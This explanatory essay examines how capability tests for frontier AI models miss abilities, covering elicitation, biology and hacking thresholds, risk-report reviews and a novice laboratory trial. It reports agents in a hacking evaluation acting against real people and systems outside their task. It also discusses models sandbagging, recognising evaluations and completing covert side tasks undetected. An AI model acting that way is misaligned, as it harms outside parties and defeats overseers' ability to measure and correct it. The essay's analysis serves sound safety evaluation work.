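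People's scores also depend on their time and motivation. Suppose careful participants would score 95% on a test with four options per question, but a fifth of the participants are paid a flat fee and guess at random to finish quickly. The average falls to 81%, and a model that scores 85% appears to beat people. Access to reference books and software can affect people's scores as much as a harness affects a model's.

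Errors can also favour people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), a paper from Princeton, re-examines an earlier claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do, and concludes that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated the models. People and the weaker models both had trouble with questions where a reasonable reader might infer more than the text strictly says. For instance, most people who are told that some of the guests left assume that others stayed. If the answer key accepts only the strict reading, that sensible inference counts as a failure of comprehension.

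The Princeton paper also analyzes the probabilities that Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, gave to the possible answers. By this more sensitive measure, the model's accuracy was at the ceiling. The earlier comparison had missed an ability the model already had, so even a system far weaker than today's had a capability overhang.

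## Can a test still show that a system lacks a dangerous ability?

A reading test that misses an ability does little harm, but developers and governments also test whether a system could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, where missing an ability could be serious. They can't safely test the dangerous act itself, so they give the system a safer, easier task and, if it fails, conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

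Evaluators can rule out a dangerous ability by showing that a system can't do an easier task. This works if any system that can do the dangerous task can also do the easier one. For example, a model that can't finish two days of research engineering can't run a month-long research project.

A system that passes an easier test may be able to do the dangerous task or may fall far short of it, just as a driver who passes a parking test may or may not be able to win a rally. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks and would need to build more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several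 weeks. It based this on past trends, a little information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

A failure can also mislead, because a system may have the ability and still fail if it refuses the task or the test is poorly set up.

Evaluators usually call a task easier when people find it easier, but the order can differ for models. Models that solve olympiad problems have misread the letters on a neon sign. If the easier task includes reading a diagram and the dangerous one doesn't, a model could fail the first and manage the second. The easier task therefore has to be something the dangerous one requires.

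### Getting the most out of a system

Evaluators try to avoid false failures through elicitation. They give the model tools, such as web search and a computer for running code, and a harness that lets it keep track of its work. Changing only two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators can also allow more computing time, so that the model can reason for longer or make many attempts and submit the best one.

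Repeated attempts matter because a rare success is easy to miss. If a model can do a task 5% of the time, it will fail 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time, and an evaluator might then conclude that it lacks the ability. Someone who made 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a bigger concern in hacking than in laboratory work, because an attacker can often retry easily and see at once what worked, while each laboratory attempt takes days and materials.

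A more expensive method is extra training on similar tasks, which teaches the model the format and removes avoidable mistakes. Developers also test versions without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a "helpful-only" version, and Anthropic states which version it used in each test.

None of these methods proves the upper limit of a model's ability. Each gives only the best result found so far, because evaluators can't try every possible prompt, tool and training run. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, whereas users may work with a model for months. A model that passes a test after extra training may have learned the skill during that training rather than already having it. The difference matters little if anyone can download the model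 and train it the same way, but it matters more if only the developer can.

How strongly a failed test suggests that a system lacks a dangerous ability depends on how good the elicitation was. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a system has the ability. If their methods would reveal it nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the chance to about 4%. If their methods would reveal it only half the time, the chance is still about 18%. Evaluators rarely know how often their methods would reveal the ability. A pass on an easy test is even weaker evidence. If four out of five systems without the ability would also pass, passing raises the chance only from 30% to about 35%.

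### Biology: from ruling out to safeguards

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same judgment about that model. In November the company concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either.

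At the lower threshold, Anthropic no longer relies on ruling the ability out. It treats Opus 5.5 as having the ability and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. A saturated test matters less under this approach, because Anthropic doesn't need to know how far above CB-1 the model is. The approach does depend on the safeguards working, which has to be tested separately.

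At the higher threshold, Anthropic still relies on a model's failures, but more on specific weaknesses than on a low total score. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Looking at specific weaknesses is a sensible way to use tests near their ceiling, since a model that could replace a scarce expert would have to overcome them. But better tools or another round of training might quickly remove those weaknesses, and the reassurance with them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

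The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research, so ratings from different dates may not be based on the same standard.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run covert influence campaigns, and the helpful-only version scored within the range that the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but if a high score is inconclusive and a low score would have counted as reassurance, no score on this test could have counted as a warning.

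### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

Written biology tests leave out hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps with it. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally screen requests turned off.

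The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

These numbers are too small to rule out a useful effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished on average, instead of about five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large. Results on individual tasks hint at a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that combined the trial's five tasks estimated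 that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial supports the view that a high score on a written test overstates what a novice can do with a model's help. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, presumably because a video shows a technique better than text does. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

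It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left. Those models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, a type of mistake newer models may make less often. Users have also had another year of practice. But better answers don't give a novice steady hands or the ability to recognize unhealthy cells, so some of the gap between tests and laboratory work probably remains. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns replacing experts.

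Anthropic's judgement that its 2026 models have reached CB-1 is compatible with the trial's results. The models are newer than those tested, someone with a basic technical background may make better use of them than a novice, and a company deciding on safeguards has good reason to act before a trial proves the danger is real. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be far more informative than another written biology test, but it would take months, and the models tested might no longer be the newest by then.

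### Hacking tests and their limits

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that leading models had outpaced the benchmarks for hacking. Many of these benchmarks were narrow puzzles, similar to capture-the-flag tasks, or searches for old bugs. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated". Slater's firm sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has a reason to praise his agents, but his complaint fits what happened to other fixed tests. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models, though keeping the questions secret won't be enough to keep them hard.

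Anthropic's newer hacking tests could still separate some models. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests reported in its System Card. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every test the company reported.

As with known biological weapons, Anthropic responded with safeguards. It set its classifiers more cautiously for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, accepting that they would also block some harmless work. It reported "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. How reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers looked and what they let the model use.

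Realistic tools can make a test dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

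The tighter controls were clearly necessary, but they may make a model's failure less informative. A model that can't break into a system from inside a sealed test might succeed with the websites and software that AISI now has to withhold. Evaluators can copy some of those resources into the test, but they must guess which ones an attacker would use.

### When safety depends on limited ability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, isn't inclined to, or would be stopped by safeguards. Anthropic's August Risk Report combines these arguments to make the case that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harmful things without being noticed.

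In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training, which aims to give a model the values its developers want. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

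The evidence that a model can't do something consists largely of tasks it has failed. If limited ability is the main reason for confidence that a model is safe, that confidence weakens when the tests become too easy, although alignment training and safeguards don't become less effective as a result. Evaluators then have to rely on trends and the developer's own information. METR's preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on background trends and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests were a small supplement. A long list of scores doesn't solve the problem if the model is near the maximum score on most of the relevant tests.

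These abilities were also improving. In September, after the period covered by the Risk Report, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. It treated this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. In August, Anthropic had included in its list of limitations the possibility that models' covert capabilities were stronger than it believed and that relevant abilities might change suddenly.

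Experience after release can supply some of the missing evidence. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's written case that the model could not automate research inadequate, but accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported such an ability. Users try far more prompts and tools than a small team of evaluators can, so their failure to find a dangerous ability is useful evidence. But this evidence arrives only after release, and there is none for a model that a company uses only internally.

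By November, METR had become less comfortable about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the same risk report, attributes Anthropic's reduced conviction on this point to the saturation of its best task-based tests. The threshold is of little use as an early warning if evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

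### Models that suspect a test

A model can also fail because it recognises a test and holds back. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on ability tests, from acting safer or more cooperative than the model otherwise would. Sandbagging would undermine the conclusion that a model lacks an ability, because better tools and more computing time won't reveal the ability if the model doesn't try. Extra training that rewards success might reveal it, but only if the model sometimes succeeds during training.

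A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself show that it has changed its behaviour. Students usually try harder when they know they are being examined. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but monitors depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, which may be incomplete. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour under those conditions is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it believes the consequences are real.

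### How much ability are the tests missing?

Researchers disagree about whether today's systems have a large capability overhang. Those who think so point out that companies move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one thoroughly. People kept finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release, and new prompting methods, tools and kinds of training often work on older models as well. A model could therefore pass a danger threshold well before any test shows it. People also tend to assume that abilities they haven't seen don't exist, so official assessments may be too optimistic.

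Sceptics reply that companies have a strong commercial incentive to get the most out of their models. Developers now train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which brings out much of what a model can easily do. Outsiders who put great effort into a better harness have often gained less than they would have by waiting half a year for the next model. Using far more computing time might bring some abilities forward by six months or a year, but few people would pay for it. On this view, models that fail at difficult work mostly do so because their thinking is too shallow, which better prompts can't fix.

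The ARC-AGI-3 result gives each side something: the official score missed a large ability, but OpenAI's own products already brought it out.

Sceptics also propose limiting the uncertainty by assuming that, with enough effort, a model would do as well on messy real-world work as on the checkable tasks it was trained for. Evaluators can then ask whether that level of ability would be dangerous. This approach was more reassuring when models struggled with long programming tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so the same assumption now implies that they could be highly capable at real-world work too.

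The sceptics are probably right about programming and mathematics, where developers have tried hardest and can check the results. Much hacking is close to programming, so a well-equipped test may come fairly close to measuring what a model can do at the time. Their case is weaker for laboratory advice, persuasion and long projects that are hard to mark, where developers have less reliable feedback. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had trouble getting useful answers even from models that did well on biology tests.

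Nobody can measure the present overhang directly, because an ability is no longer part of the overhang once a test brings it out. But evaluators could measure a past overhang by taking a model from a year ago, applying today's best tools and training methods, and comparing the results with those of its original safety tests. If the old model proved far more capable than its testers had reported, the safety margins for current models should be wider.
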